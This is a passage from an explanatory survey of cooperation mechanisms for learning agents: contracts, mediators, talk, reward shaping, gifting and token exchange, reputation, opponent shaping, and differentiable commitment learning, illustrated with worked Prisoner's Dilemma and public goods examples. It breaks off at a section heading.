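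Agents can veto a contract only in the second phase. In the first, they play under whatever contract the method samples, including ones they would have vetoed. This seems acceptable if one developer trains all the agents in simulation before anything is at stake, but it is less clear how rival firms' agents would go through such a phase together.

The experiments covered simple games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, and three games played over many steps. In Harvest, agents gather apples that grow back more slowly where few are left, and each agent has an incentive to take too many. In Cleanup, the apples grow only if an agent keeps a nearby river clean. Emergency Merge is a traffic game in which ordinary cars can hold up an ambulance. Groups had two, four or eight agents where the game allowed it.

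The contracts in these experiments were much simpler than those in the theorem. The designers fixed the form of the contract, and the agents only had to agree on an amount. In Cleanup, for example, the contract set how much the other agents paid an agent for each piece of pollution it removed, so the agents did not have to discover that they should pay for cleaning.

Christoffersen and colleagues compared MOCA with selfish agents trained separately, a single controller trained on the total reward, agents that could give reward to one another without a contract, and contracts without the two-phase training. Contracts raised social welfare above what the selfish agents achieved, but the results appear only in bar charts, without exact numbers in the text, so the size of the gain is hard to tell. The comparison with the selfish agents shows that payments can work in games with many steps, at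 least when someone has chosen a suitable form of contract beforehand. The baselines did not include agents that bind their actions, so we can't tell from these experiments whether binding payments or binding actions works better.

### Would anyone agree to clean the river?

Christoffersen and colleagues, however, argue against binding actions, using Cleanup as their example. An agent that agrees to clean gives up its harvest and gets nothing in return under an agreement about actions, so no agent would agree to clean.

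A simplified version of the game with two agents shows when this is right. If neither cleans, each harvests 1 apple per step. If one cleans, it harvests nothing and the other harvests 6. In a plan that lasts a single step, the cleaner would get 0 apples instead of 1, so it refuses, as Christoffersen and colleagues say. With payments, the harvester could pay the cleaner between 1 and 5 apples' worth of reward, and both would gain.

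But the agents can also take turns if a plan binds them for two steps. The agent that cleans first gets 0 and then 6, instead of 1 and then 1. With a discount factor γ, it prefers the plan if 6γ > 1 + γ, which means γ > 0.2. The other agent harvests first and does even better. The objection therefore fails in this version of the game. Agents in the game that Zhu and colleagues constructed could agree to alternate for the same reason.

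Payments can help where turn-taking fails. Suppose only one of the two agents can clean, and the river is dirty again as soon as that agent stops. It gets 0 when it cleans and at most 1 when it doesn't, so no plan of any length benefits it. If the river stayed clean for a while, the agent could clean first and harvest later, so a long plan might work again, though a payment helps in either case.

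Turn-taking is also harder to arrange in larger groups. If eight agents each have to clean for one step out of eight, they must all propose different steps. Eight agents picking at random would manage this about once in 400 attempts, and a single refusal would then cancel the plan. With payments, they only need to agree on a price for cleaning, and any agent that finds the price high enough can take the job.

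The objection thus applies to agreements that last one step. It also applies to longer ones when the agents differ too much to repay favours in kind, and payments then have an advantage that better learning cannot remove. For similar agents that can bind themselves for long enough, the objection is mainly that the plan is hard to find.

### Promises that nobody can refuse

The theorem on formal contracts may surprise an economist who knows Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005). In that paper, players can also make binding offers of payments that depend on what everyone does, before they choose their actions. The outcome is not always efficient, even though the players have complete information and contracting costs nothing. The paper's examples include public goods, commons and competition between firms.

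A small change to the Prisoner's Dilemma shows what goes wrong. Let a lone defector get 0.5 instead of 0. Mutual cooperation still has the highest social welfare, at −2, compared with −2.5 when one player exploits the other. Suppose each player has promised payments that together make both cooperate, for −1 each. The row player can do better with a different promise:

- It promises to hand back anything that the column player's promise would bring it, which cancels that promise.
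- It also promises to pay slightly more than 1 if the column player cooperates.

The row player then defects. The column player gets slightly more than −2 by cooperating and exactly −2 by defecting, so it cooperates. After the payment, the row player has slightly less than −0.5, which is better than −1. The column player could do the same in reverse. Mutual cooperation would deter both players only if it gave each about −0.5, or −1 in total. The total available is only −2, so no pair of promises can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

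With the original payoffs, the same manoeuvre would give the row player 0 − 1 = −1, which equals its payoff from mutual cooperation. The standard Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore a boundary case, and a slightly larger temptation to defect would break the agreement.

Jackson and Wilkie's players make their promises separately, and a promise takes effect whether or not its recipient wants it. In formal contracting, there is a single contract that any agent can veto. A later paper, *Efficient equilibrium side contracts*, suggests that this difference is important. It adds binding offers about accepting or rejecting side payments. If the players' contracts can depend on each other, any actions that maximise the total payoff can then occur in equilibrium. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, players can also sustain more efficiency, of a certain type, by making offers in turn than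 by making them simultaneously.

Jackson and Wilkie's result is therefore consistent with the theorem on formal contracts, but the theorem depends on rules that somebody has to impose. If agents could keep making side promises after accepting a contract, the manoeuvre might work again. A developer who lets agents pay each other would need to decide who may propose, who may refuse, and whether a signed contract excludes further payments.

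Andreoni and Varian tested such a mechanism in the laboratory in *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999), letting each player offer to pay the other for cooperating. In the payoffs used here, the other player's cooperation is worth 2 to a player, and an offer of just over 1 is enough to obtain it. If both make that offer, both cooperate and the payments cancel out, so theory predicts an efficient outcome. The subjects cooperated more often when they could make offers, but much less often than predicted. Andreoni and Varian also found signs that the subjects' taste for cooperation and fairness interacted with the payments.

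The artificial learners considered here have no such preferences unless someone trains them in, so this difficulty may not apply to them. But their behaviour will probably also differ from equilibrium. The subjects did not always reach the efficient equilibrium, even though they only had to choose an offer and an action in a small game.

### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator leaves rewards unchanged and acts for the agents that delegate to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suitable mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone.

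| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| **Delegate** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better by 1 if the other player delegates too. The payoffs are the same as with the commitment device of Kalai and colleagues, but here the players have to trust a third party. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since delegating alone doesn't change a player's payoff.

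Monderer and Tennenholtz developed the general theory in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). They showed that in symmetric games, where all players have the same options and payoffs, a mediator can always play a socially optimal strategy such that delegating to it is an equilibrium. The mediator needs no messages from the players except their consent. Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in equilibria that are also robust to groups of players leaving together.

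The theory assumes a mediator whose strategy is already fixed. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) instead train the mediator alongside the agents. They object that the field often counts an increase in social welfare as cooperation even if the designer achieved it by changing the agents' rewards. In their example, an engineer can choose the rewards of self-driving cars but not those of the people inside them. Cooperation should therefore be an equilibrium, so that no agent could do better by leaving.

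Each agent in their method learns from its own experience only, and has one extra action, which is to delegate. The mediator observes what the delegating agents observe and knows who they are. In its simplest form, which Ivanov and colleagues call naive, it maximises the sum of the expected returns of the agents in the coalition C, the group that has delegated:

maximise Σ Vⱼ(C) over the agents j in C

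This objective does not account for whether agents will want to delegate, so the paper adds two constraints. C − i denotes the coalition without agent i, and C + i denotes the coalition with it.

- *Incentive compatibility*: an agent in the coalition should expect at least as much as it would outside, so Vᵢ(C) ≥ Vᵢ(C − i).
- *Encouragement*: an agent outside the coalition should not expect more than it would inside, so Vᵢ(C + i) ≥ Vᵢ(C).

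Both constraints hold on average over the coalitions that might form, because an agent has to decide before it knows who else will delegate.

In training, each constraint has a weight, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, which rises while the constraint is violated and falls while it is satisfied with a margin. When the mediator chooses an action for agent i, it maximises the coalition's total reward, plus agent i's own reward times an extra weight, minus the weighted rewards of agents outside the coalition. To adjust the weights, the mediator has to estimate what an agent would have received if it had decided differently, so it learns to predict the returns of all the agents, including those that have not delegated.

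### Keeping free riders out

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even the naive mediator is enough to produce cooperation. Without it, both agents in the experiments of Ivanov and colleagues cooperated less than 1% of the time. With it, they delegated about 96% of the time, and when both delegated, the mediator cooperated for them about 98% of the time.

With three agents in the public goods game, the naive mediator ends up with a coalition of two and a free rider. If all three contribute, each gets 1. If only two delegate and the mediator contributes for both, they get 1/3 each, while the third agent keeps its unit, takes its share of the pool, and gets 4/3. The third agent therefore prefers to stay out. The other two stay in because a lone delegator would get 0.

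The constrained mediator makes free riding less attractive by sometimes not contributing for a coalition of two. If it contributes with probability 0.75, the third agent expects 0.75 × 4/3 = 1 from staying out, the same as it would get by joining. The two members would expect only 0.25 each, but the agents no longer end up in a coalition of two. The trained mediator came close to this solution, contributing with probability 0.774 for a coalition of two and almost always for a coalition of three.

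The table gives the average reward that Ivanov and colleagues report, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the ten-round version, agents can contribute half of what they own in each round, so early contributions compound. They either choose again in every round whether to delegate or choose once for the whole game.

| Public goods game | Agents | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
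| One round | 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| One round | 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| One round | 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |
| Ten rounds, choice every round | 3 | 0.019 | 0.145 | 0.478 |
| Ten rounds, choice every round | 10 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.729 |
| Ten rounds, one choice | 3 | 0.017 | 0.963 | 0.986 |
| Ten rounds, one choice | 10 | 0.000 | 0.788 | 0.787 |

In the larger one-round games, the mediator succeeds only with the constraints. In the ten-round games, a longer commitment can have much the same effect. When ten agents decide only once whether to commit, the naive and constrained mediators perform almost equally well. An agent that can leave after every round has many chances to exploit the others, while one that decides once has to consider the whole game. This fits what Zhu and colleagues found about plans over several steps. Much of the benefit therefore comes from taking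 away the agents' right to leave halfway.

Ivanov and colleagues chose games where it is easy to see what the agents should do together, so that the only difficulty was getting them to agree. Their results are good evidence that a learned mediator can handle incentives, but they don't show that it could find a good joint plan in a game like Cleanup.

### What a mediator cannot do without payments

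When one agent has to lose for the group to gain, a mediator that controls only actions faces the same obstacle as an agreement on actions. Ivanov and colleagues built a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma to study this. Mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2, but the second player can also sacrifice itself, which gives the first player 5 and the second nothing.

The naive mediator was trained to maximise the group's welfare, so it learned to choose the sacrifice, which has the highest total. The second player would get 0 by delegating and 1 by defecting, so it almost never delegated. Both players ended up defecting, for a total of 2.

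The constrained mediator can improve on this with a lottery. If it chooses mutual cooperation half the time and the sacrifice half the time, the second player's expected payoff is 1, just enough to make it indifferent to delegating. The first player's expected payoff is 3.5, for a total of 4.5. In training, the mediator settled on about 60% cooperation and 40% sacrifice. Both players almost always delegated, and social welfare was about 4.35.

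A formal contract could do better. Suppose the first player agrees to pay 1.5 whenever the second sacrifices itself. The first player defects, and the second then gets 1.5 if it sacrifices itself and 1 if it defects, so it sacrifices itself. The players end up with 3.5 and 1.5, for a total of 5. Both do at least as well as under the lottery, and the second player doesn't have to gamble. The mediator, however, works without a way to transfer reward, which may be decisive if the agents value things they cannot transfer.

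### What the agents have to trust

A contract requires the agents to trust whoever checks the conditions and transfers the payments. A mediator requires more trust because it acts in the agents' place.

Before delegating, agents must trust the mediator's aims. Ivanov and colleagues define the mediator as benevolent and train it to maximise the sum of the delegating agents' rewards. The constraints partly answer Zhu and colleagues' objection to relying on such a third party, since an agent that expects to lose by delegating can refuse. But they protect an agent only on average and only as well as training enforces them. In the experiments, each constraint had a single weight for all situations. Ivanov and colleagues suggest this may be one reason the constrained mediator did only moderately well in the ten-round game in which three agents chose every round whether to delegate. An agent that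 commits to delegating for all ten rounds also cannot leave if the mediator treats it badly in the second round.

The mediator must also correctly identify which agents have delegated. If an agent could pretend to delegate and then defect, the mediator would cooperate on behalf of the others and expose them to exploitation. Ivanov and colleagues prevent this by having the mediator carry out the delegated actions centrally. They mention but do not test cryptography as a possible substitute, an idea that goes back to Monderer and Tennenholtz.

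Training requires a different kind of trust, because the mediator learns from the observations and rewards of every agent, including those outside the coalition. After training, it no longer needs all of this information. Sharing the information is easy when one company trains all the agents. Competing firms, however, would have to reveal their agents' goals and performance to the mediator, and they might refuse even if they were willing to delegate.

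Finally, the guarantee holds only for agents that leave one at a time. Two agents might gain by leaving together even if neither would gain by leaving alone. Monderer and Tennenholtz studied equilibria that rule this out, but Ivanov and colleagues leave such equilibria to future work because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of agents. Their largest experiment has 25 agents, which can form more than 33 million groups.

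## The case for cooperating without binding agreements

Contracts, mediators and commitments all need something to enforce them, which is often missing. Fearon's gunslingers, for example, have no sheriff to enforce an agreement between them. Similarly, two companies' agents may meet in a place that neither company controls, where nobody can make an agent carry out an action or hand over a payment. Even where enforcement is possible, it takes work, because somebody has to observe what the agents did, judge whether it broke the agreement, and impose the penalty.

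Agents can also abuse the power to bind, as in the row player's commitment in Game 50 and the alliances against a third player. If the rules instead require everyone's consent, a single agent can block an agreement that all the others want.

People often cooperate without enforcement. They talk, care about each other, give gifts, meet again, and learn how others respond. Researchers have tried versions of each with learning agents. If one works well enough, agents don't need a commitment device.

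### Talk between learning agents

Talk can help self-interested players in many negotiations, though not in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knows what one unit of each item is worth to itself, from 0 to 10, but not what it is worth to the other. When one agent values the peppers and the other the cherries, both can do well if they find this out. The agents take turns proposing a division, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they don't agree within a randomly chosen limit of four to ten turns, both get nothing.

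The agents had up to two channels. The proposal channel showed each agent the division that the other proposed, and a proposal bound its proposer if the other agent accepted it. The linguistic channel carried strings of arbitrary symbols that had no initial meaning and were not binding, so it was cheap talk. Self-interested agents trained on their own reward, and *prosocial* agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards. The table shows what share of the highest possible joint reward each kind of pair obtained on average.

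| Open channels | Self-interested | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77% | 95% |
| Messages only | 75% | 99% |
| Proposals and messages | 87% | 92% |

Self-interested agents did no better with messages than without communication, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol. When the agents were prosocial, the second agent learned to report its hidden values, and the first used them to work out the best division. A classifier could recover those values from the prosocial agents' messages 81% of the time, compared with 25% for self-interested agents and 20% without any messages.

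This experiment does not quite compare binding with non-binding offers, because an accepted proposal determined the division in every condition. When the proposal channel was closed, however, an agent had to accept an offer it could not see. The agents also had no memory of earlier games, so they could not punish a liar. Cao and colleagues suspected that talk would become more credible if the same agents met repeatedly. But the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports similarly negative results for plain cheap talk between self-interested agents in social dilemmas that last many steps.

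### Promises and pledges between people

Talk works better between people, who often keep promises that nobody enforces. In the working paper *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026) tested this online with 3,003 participants. Five players move in order, and each either passes or ends the game by taking. Whoever takes in position *i* gets 10*i* points and the others get 5 each. If all five pass, each gets 30. A self-interested last player takes, because taking gives 50 points. The fourth player should foresee this and take first. The same reasoning applies to each earlier player, so the first player should take immediately.

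When participants could not communicate, 61% passed. The figure rose to 69% when everyone after the first player had to promise the preceding player either to pass or to take. It was 64% when promises were optional and 60% when they cost a fee, neither significantly different from 61%. People kept about four out of five promises to pass in every version, so compulsory promises apparently helped because more people made them.

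Casal and colleagues suggest that participants disliked going back on their word. Self-interested learners have no such dislike, so we can infer little about them from this evidence.

Przepiorka and Diekmann (2020) compared promises with contracts in *Binding Contracts, Non-Binding Promises and Social Feedback*. Students in groups of five divided 100 units between two investments in each of ten rounds. One investment earned 35% but lowered everyone's payoff in that round and every later one, while the other earned 5% and did no harm. With no way to commit, students put an average of 26.3 units into the harmless investment. When they could promise to put everything into it, the average was 35.0, which is not a statistically significant increase. When they could sign a contract that took effect only if all five signed, the average was 53.8.

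Students who made the promise started well above the rest but had fallen to the same level by the last three rounds. Some of this decline was harmless, because the damage from breaking the promise in the last two rounds had too little time to outweigh the extra earnings. But the decline began early, when breaking the promise did hurt the group.

The contract results partly support both sides of the argument. In four of the twelve groups everyone signed, and a computer then put all their money into the harmless investment. A quarter of the students refused to sign, which kept the contract from taking effect in the other eight groups. The average in those groups was 30.8, not significantly more than with no contract on offer.

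Binding pledges also vary in whom they bind. In *The Effects of Communication and Commitment in a Public-Goods Social Dilemma*, Chen and Komorita (1994) let group members make pledges before deciding how much to contribute to a public good. Pledges raised cooperation, but the effect depended on how much commitment they required. In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) put contributions at up to 73% of what members had when one member's pledge bound the whole group to the same amount, and at 36% when it bound only the member who made it. This fits the theory, since an unconditional pledge exposes the person who makes it to exploitation. But the group pledge also bound members who had not agreed to it, so it was not voluntary for everyone.

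Kurzban and colleagues tested a weaker form of commitment, based on Schelling's suggestion that two wary donors could each give a little at a time and wait for the other to match it. Groups of five had 90 seconds in each round to adjust their contributions while watching everyone else's. In half the groups, members could raise or lower their contributions until time ran out, so the early figures committed them to little. In the other half, they could only raise them.

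With only five groups in each condition, the difference in average contributions was not significant. Over the ten rounds, however, contributions fell when members could take them back and stayed fairly stable when they could not. Small irreversible steps may therefore help sustain cooperation with very little enforcement, although contributions remained moderate.

### Giving agents a stake in each other's reward

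The prosocial agents of Cao and colleagues cooperated because their training reward included the other agent's reward. This is a case of *reward shaping*, which means changing the reward that an agent trains on. In a simple version, agent *i* trains on

Rᵢ + wRⱼ

where *w* is the weight on the other agent's reward. A weight of 0 gives a self-interested agent and a weight of 1 a fully prosocial one.

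In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other 2, whatever the other does. It therefore changes the agent's shaped reward by −1 + 2w, and cooperation is strictly dominant if *w* exceeds one half. With w = 0.75, the row player's shaped rewards are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1.75 | −3 |
| **Defect** | −2.25 | −3.5 |

Cooperating is better by 0.5 in both columns. If *p* and *q* are again the two agents' probabilities of cooperating, the agent's expected shaped reward is

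V = −2(1 + w) + (2w − 1)p + (2 − w)q

The slope with respect to *p* is 2w − 1, so a gradient learner moves towards cooperation even while the other agent defects. A larger group may need a smaller weight. In the public goods game with three agents, a contributor loses 1/3 and each of the other two gains 2/3, so any *w* above one quarter is enough.

Whoever trains the agents chooses *w*, without needing their consent. If one company trains a whole fleet of delivery robots and cares about their total performance, it can set the weight itself and does not need contracts or votes.

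Separate owners who each care only about their own agent's original reward face the original Prisoner's Dilemma again, with *w* in place of the action. Suppose each owner chooses between *w* = 0.75 and *w* = 0. If the other owner chooses 0.75, that owner's agent will cooperate, so choosing 0 earns a reward of 0 instead of −1. If the other owner chooses 0, choosing 0 as well earns −2 instead of −3. To escape the dilemma, the owners would need a binding agreement about *w* and some way to inspect each other's training.

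A self-interested agent can take advantage of the more generous owner's agent, as Cao and colleagues' experiments show. They trained a self-interested agent with ten others, half of them prosocial. When it moved first and used proposals, it got 82% of the maximum reward it could have obtained from its prosocial partners. When it could also tell its partners apart, it got nearly all of that reward.

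### Gifts and tokens

In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), Wang, Beliaev and colleagues object that reward shaping assumes somebody can force the agents to be prosocial. They instead let selfish agents give away some of their own reward, so each agent chooses whether to give.

Their results concern coordination games, such as the stag hunt described earlier, where a lone defector gets −1.5. In that game, an agent gains by cooperating only if the other cooperates more than two times in three, so learners that start out cooperating half the time drift into mutual defection. If lone defectors gave 0.5 to the cooperator, the threshold would fall to one time in three, and the same learners would drift towards cooperation. Giving lowers the giver's own payoff, so selfish agents should eventually stop, but by then they may be cooperating often enough to continue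 without gifts.

An equilibrium's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Wang and colleagues use this idea to analyse gifting, and show numerically and in experiments that gifting leads learners to the better equilibrium more often in risky coordination games.

Gifts help less in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a selfish recipient has no reason to return the favour. In *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange*, Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022) tested two forms of gifting in a repeated version of the game. Play ended in mutual defection whether the gift came out of the giver's own reward or a separate budget.

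Their own method, *Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange* (MATE), lets the recipient answer. After each step:

1. Each agent checks whether the step went at least as well as it expected, that is, whether r + γV(next) − V(now) ≥ 0. Here r is its reward and V its estimate of future returns. If so, it sends its neighbours a token worth a fixed amount *x*.
2. Each recipient adds the token to its own reward and makes the same check. It sends back +x if the result is at least as good as expected, and −x if it is worse.
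3. Each agent then trains on its reward plus the largest token it received plus the lowest answer it received.

Suppose two learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma currently expect −1.5 per step, and a token is worth 1. If both cooperate, each gets −1, which beats its expectation. Both send tokens, both answer with +1, and each trains on −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. If only the row player defects, it gets 0 and sends a token. The column player has −3 and the token brings it to −2, still below −1.5, so it answers with −1. If both defect, neither sends anything. At this stage of training, the rewards they learn from are:

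| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
| **Defect** | −1, −2 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better by 2 against a cooperator and no worse against a defector. The numbers change with the agents' expectations, but the example shows why the answer matters, since the defector would keep its 0 without it.

In Phan and colleagues' experiments, MATE was among the methods that produced the most cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A variant that compared each reward with the average of past rewards and ignored the future ended in mutual defection. In Harvest with six agents, ordinary independent learners earned about as much in total as agents trained with MATE. With twelve agents, those trained with MATE earned the most and remained stable, while agents trained with the other methods gradually began to attack one another to keep the apples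 for themselves.

The designer has to set the token's value beforehand. *MEDIATE* (2024), a later extension, calls this a central limitation. If the value is too low, the token may not outweigh the temptation to defect, and if it is too high, agents may learn to bribe the others.

A deeper problem is that a MATE token takes no reward from its sender and exists only in the recipient's training, whereas the gifting method of Wang and colleagues takes reward from the giver. An owner who cares about the original reward would therefore prefer an agent that ignores the tokens, and such an agent again earns more by defecting.

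Phan and colleagues tested the effect of one agent ignoring part or all of the MATE protocol. In Harvest with twelve agents, the group did as well as before. In Coin, an agent gains 1 for each coin it collects, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. With four agents, one defector noticeably reduced cooperation, though it stayed above the level of independent learners. Both results are for the group, so they don't show whether the defector benefited. MATE needs no central authority, but the agents' owners still have to install it and leave it switched on.

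### Repetition and reputation

The threat of later punishment deters defection only if the agents value the future enough. Suppose a player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Against this player, cooperating brings −1 in every round, while defecting brings 0 once and −2 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if the discount factor γ is at least one half. The punishment is self-enforcing because once both players expect defection, defecting is each one's best reply.

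Phan and colleagues' repeated Prisoner's Dilemma used a discount factor of 0.95, far above this threshold, and let the agents see what both had done in the previous round. Repetition could therefore make cooperation worthwhile, but independent learners still ended in mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium of the repeated game.

Reputation extends the same logic to agents who may never meet twice. Suppose a defection becomes known with probability ρ, and everyone then defects against the culprit. The defector gains 1 immediately and risks losing 1 in every later round, so cooperating pays if

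ργ / (1 − γ) ≥ 1

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, detecting one defection in nine is enough to sustain cooperation. But agents need a reliable record of who did what and a way to distinguish an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment. The threat of a bad reputation does not deter an agent that can return under a new name.

Przepiorka and Diekmann found some human evidence for this mechanism in a second experiment, in which students could rate each other's investments. Ratings made no difference when only the rated student could see them, but cooperation was significantly higher when the whole group could, even though a bad rating cost nobody any money. The students may have been ashamed of a bad rating or expected others to respond to it, and only the second reason would apply to a self-interested learner.

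Recognising partners can also help an exploiter. In the community of agents that Cao and colleagues studied, the self-interested agent used its partners' name tags to take more from the prosocial ones. A record of past behaviour protects cooperators only if others use it to reward them.

### Shaping how the other agent learns

A small model shows why independent learners miss the benefits of reciprocity. Suppose the row player copies the column player's last action with probability *k* and otherwise defects. If the column player cooperates with probability *q*, the average payoffs over many rounds are

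- row player: −2 + (2 − k)q
- column player: −2 + (2k − 1)q

If *k* is above one half, the column player gains by cooperating. This is the same threshold as for the weight *w*, but here the rewards are unchanged. The row player would benefit too, because its payoff rises with *q*. Yet the slope of its payoff with respect to *k* is −*q*, so an independent learner reduces *k*. It treats the other agent's behaviour as fixed and accounts only for the payoff it loses by reciprocating.

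*Opponent shaping* takes into account that the other agent is learning. The method that gave rise to much of this work is *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), from 2018. In a simple version, the row player assumes that the column player is about to take a gradient step, which changes *q* by a learning rate η times the column player's slope, or η(2k − 1). It then maximises its own payoff after that step. The slope with respect to *k* becomes

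−q + η(5 − 4k)

If *k* and *q* are both one half, this equals −0.5 + 3η, which is positive when η is above one sixth. The row player then learns to reciprocate more, because doing so leads the column player to cooperate.

Opponent shaping cannot work in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where the column player's slope is −1 whatever the row player does. It requires repeated play and a partner that is still learning. LOLA was among the most cooperative methods in the repeated game in the results Phan and colleagues compared. But they point out that it requires access to the other agents' objectives and histories, and that it uses second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large neural networks.

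An agent that can shape its partner may also prefer to exploit it. In the model above, once the column player always cooperates, the row player gets −*k* and the column player gets 2*k* − 3. With *k* = 1, both get −1. The row player does better with *k* just above one half, which is barely enough to keep the column player cooperating. The row player then gets nearly −0.5, while the column player gets only slightly more than the −2 it would get from mutual defection. The column player never agreed to this, and it cannot refuse as long as it only follows its gradient.

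*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the idea to language-model agents. In a repeated stag hunt, 90% of runs without shaping ended in the worse equilibrium, and the paper reports that shaping can resolve this kind of coordination failure. In a cooperative version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the experimenters changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its own best outcome. This removed its reason to exploit the other agent, so we can't tell from this test whether an ordinary self-interested shaper would settle for mutual cooperation. The stag hunt result is more encouraging, but in that game the same outcome is already best for both agents.

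Other recent work aims to make shaping less dependent on hand-written rules. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) searches for the learning rules. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) has agents infer what their partner is like from the interaction. Both approaches would suit agents that cannot inspect each other's training, but an agent that predicts its partner better can also exploit that partner more easily.

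### What each approach requires

Even without binding agreements, reward shaping between agents with separate owners requires consent and enforcement, whereas opponent shaping requires neither.

| Approach | What it changes | Who must consent | What must be enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | Information | Nobody | Nothing |
| Reward shaping | Rewards used in training | Each agent's owner | With separate owners, the agreed weights |
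| Gifting | Rewards | The giver | Delivery of the gift |
| Token exchange (MATE) | Rewards used in training | Each agent's owner | That agents go on learning from the tokens |
| Opponent shaping | None of these directly; the shaper's behaviour changes what pays for the other agent | Nobody | Nothing |
| Formal contracts | Rewards | Every agent that the contract covers | The transfers |
| Mediators | Available actions | Each agent that delegates | The mediator's control of delegated actions |
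| Commitments in a Markov commitment game | Available actions | Every agent | The accepted actions |

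## Whether learners find and accept good agreements

When agents can bind their actions by mutual consent, cooperation becomes an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mutual defection remains one too. Which equilibrium learners reach depends on whether they start voting selectively before they stop proposing cooperation.

A short calculation shows how this race works. Suppose both players defect when they have no agreement, so each gets −2. Let A be the probability that they both accept a plan of mutual cooperation, and B the probability that they both accept a plan in which only one of them cooperates. The other player proposes cooperation with probability *q*. Compared with no agreement, a player gains 1 from mutual cooperation, gains 2 from defecting against a cooperator, and loses 1 from cooperating alone. Proposing cooperation therefore brings an average gain of qA − (1 − q)B,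 while proposing defection brings 2qB. Proposing cooperation is better if

A / B > (1 + q) / q

If the other player proposes cooperation half the time, a player learns to propose it too only if mutual cooperation passes more than three times as often as one-sided plans. If the other player proposes it only one time in ten, mutual cooperation has to pass more than eleven times as often. Untrained voters pass all plans equally often, so both players first learn to propose defection. The longer this continues, the rarer cooperative proposals become and the more selective voters must be to reverse the trend.

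Differentiable commitment learning (DCL), which Zhu and colleagues presented at the AISTATS conference in 2025, is meant to help agents win this race.

### How DCL trains an agent

Each agent's proposal policy φᵢ, commitment policy ψᵢ and action policy πᵢ are small neural networks. A fourth network estimates Qᵢ(s, x), the agent's expected return from joint action x in state s. Training repeats four steps:

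1. The agents play a batch of games with their current policies.
2. For every step of every game, each agent adds up the discounted rewards it received from then on. It adjusts its value network to reduce the squared difference between this sum and the network's estimate for the joint action the agents took.
3. Each agent uses the value network to estimate a gradient for each of its three policies.
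4. Each agent moves its policies a little along these gradients and discards the batch.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the last step is wasteful. Methods that reuse old games need less data, but those games come from policies the agents no longer follow, which can bias the estimates.

The value network does not need the proposals or the votes as inputs, because rewards and state changes depend only on the agents' actions. The same network can therefore estimate the value of both a plan m and independent actions a. The difference, Qᵢ(s, m) − Qᵢ(s, a), is agent i's estimated gain from the agreement.

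Estimating values for joint actions also helps with non-stationarity. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, it preserves the assumption of a stationary environment, because Qᵢ is just the payoff table. In a longer game, Qᵢ also includes later rewards, which depend on policies that are still changing, so Zhu and colleagues' general claim that it preserves this assumption is rather strong.

### The three gradients

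All three gradients build on a *score term*. The expression ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make action aᵢ more probable. The score term is the average, over many samples, of this expression multiplied by the value that followed the action. Changing the parameters in the direction of the score term makes actions that led to high values more probable.

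As before, z is 1 if every agent accepts and 0 otherwise. Let Uᵢ = z·Qᵢ(s, m) + (1 − z)·Qᵢ(s, a), which is the value the agent gets once the votes are in. The gradient for the action policy is then proportional to

E[(1 − z) · Qᵢ(s, a) · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s)]

The factor 1 − z means that an agent learns how to act independently only from steps without an agreement.

For the commitment policy, let z₋ᵢ be 1 if all the *other* agents accept. The gradient is proportional to

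E[Uᵢ · ∇ log ψᵢ(cᵢ | s, m) + z₋ᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, m) − Qᵢ(s, a)) · ∇cᵢ]

The second part reflects that an agent's vote matters only if all the other agents accept. When they do, the agent shifts towards accepting if the plan is worth more than independent play, and towards refusing if it is worth less.

The gradient for the proposal policy has the most parts:

E[Uᵢ · (∇ log φᵢ(mᵢ | s) + Σⱼ ∇ log ψⱼ(cⱼ | s, m)) + (Qᵢ(s, m) − Qᵢ(s, a)) · Σⱼ z₋ⱼ · ∇cⱼ]

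The sums run over all agents, including agent i. An independent learner would have only the part with φᵢ and would discover by trial and error which proposals pass. A proposal affects the agent's return through everyone's votes, so the other parts estimate how each agent's vote would have changed if the proposal had been slightly different.

### Learning through other agents' votes

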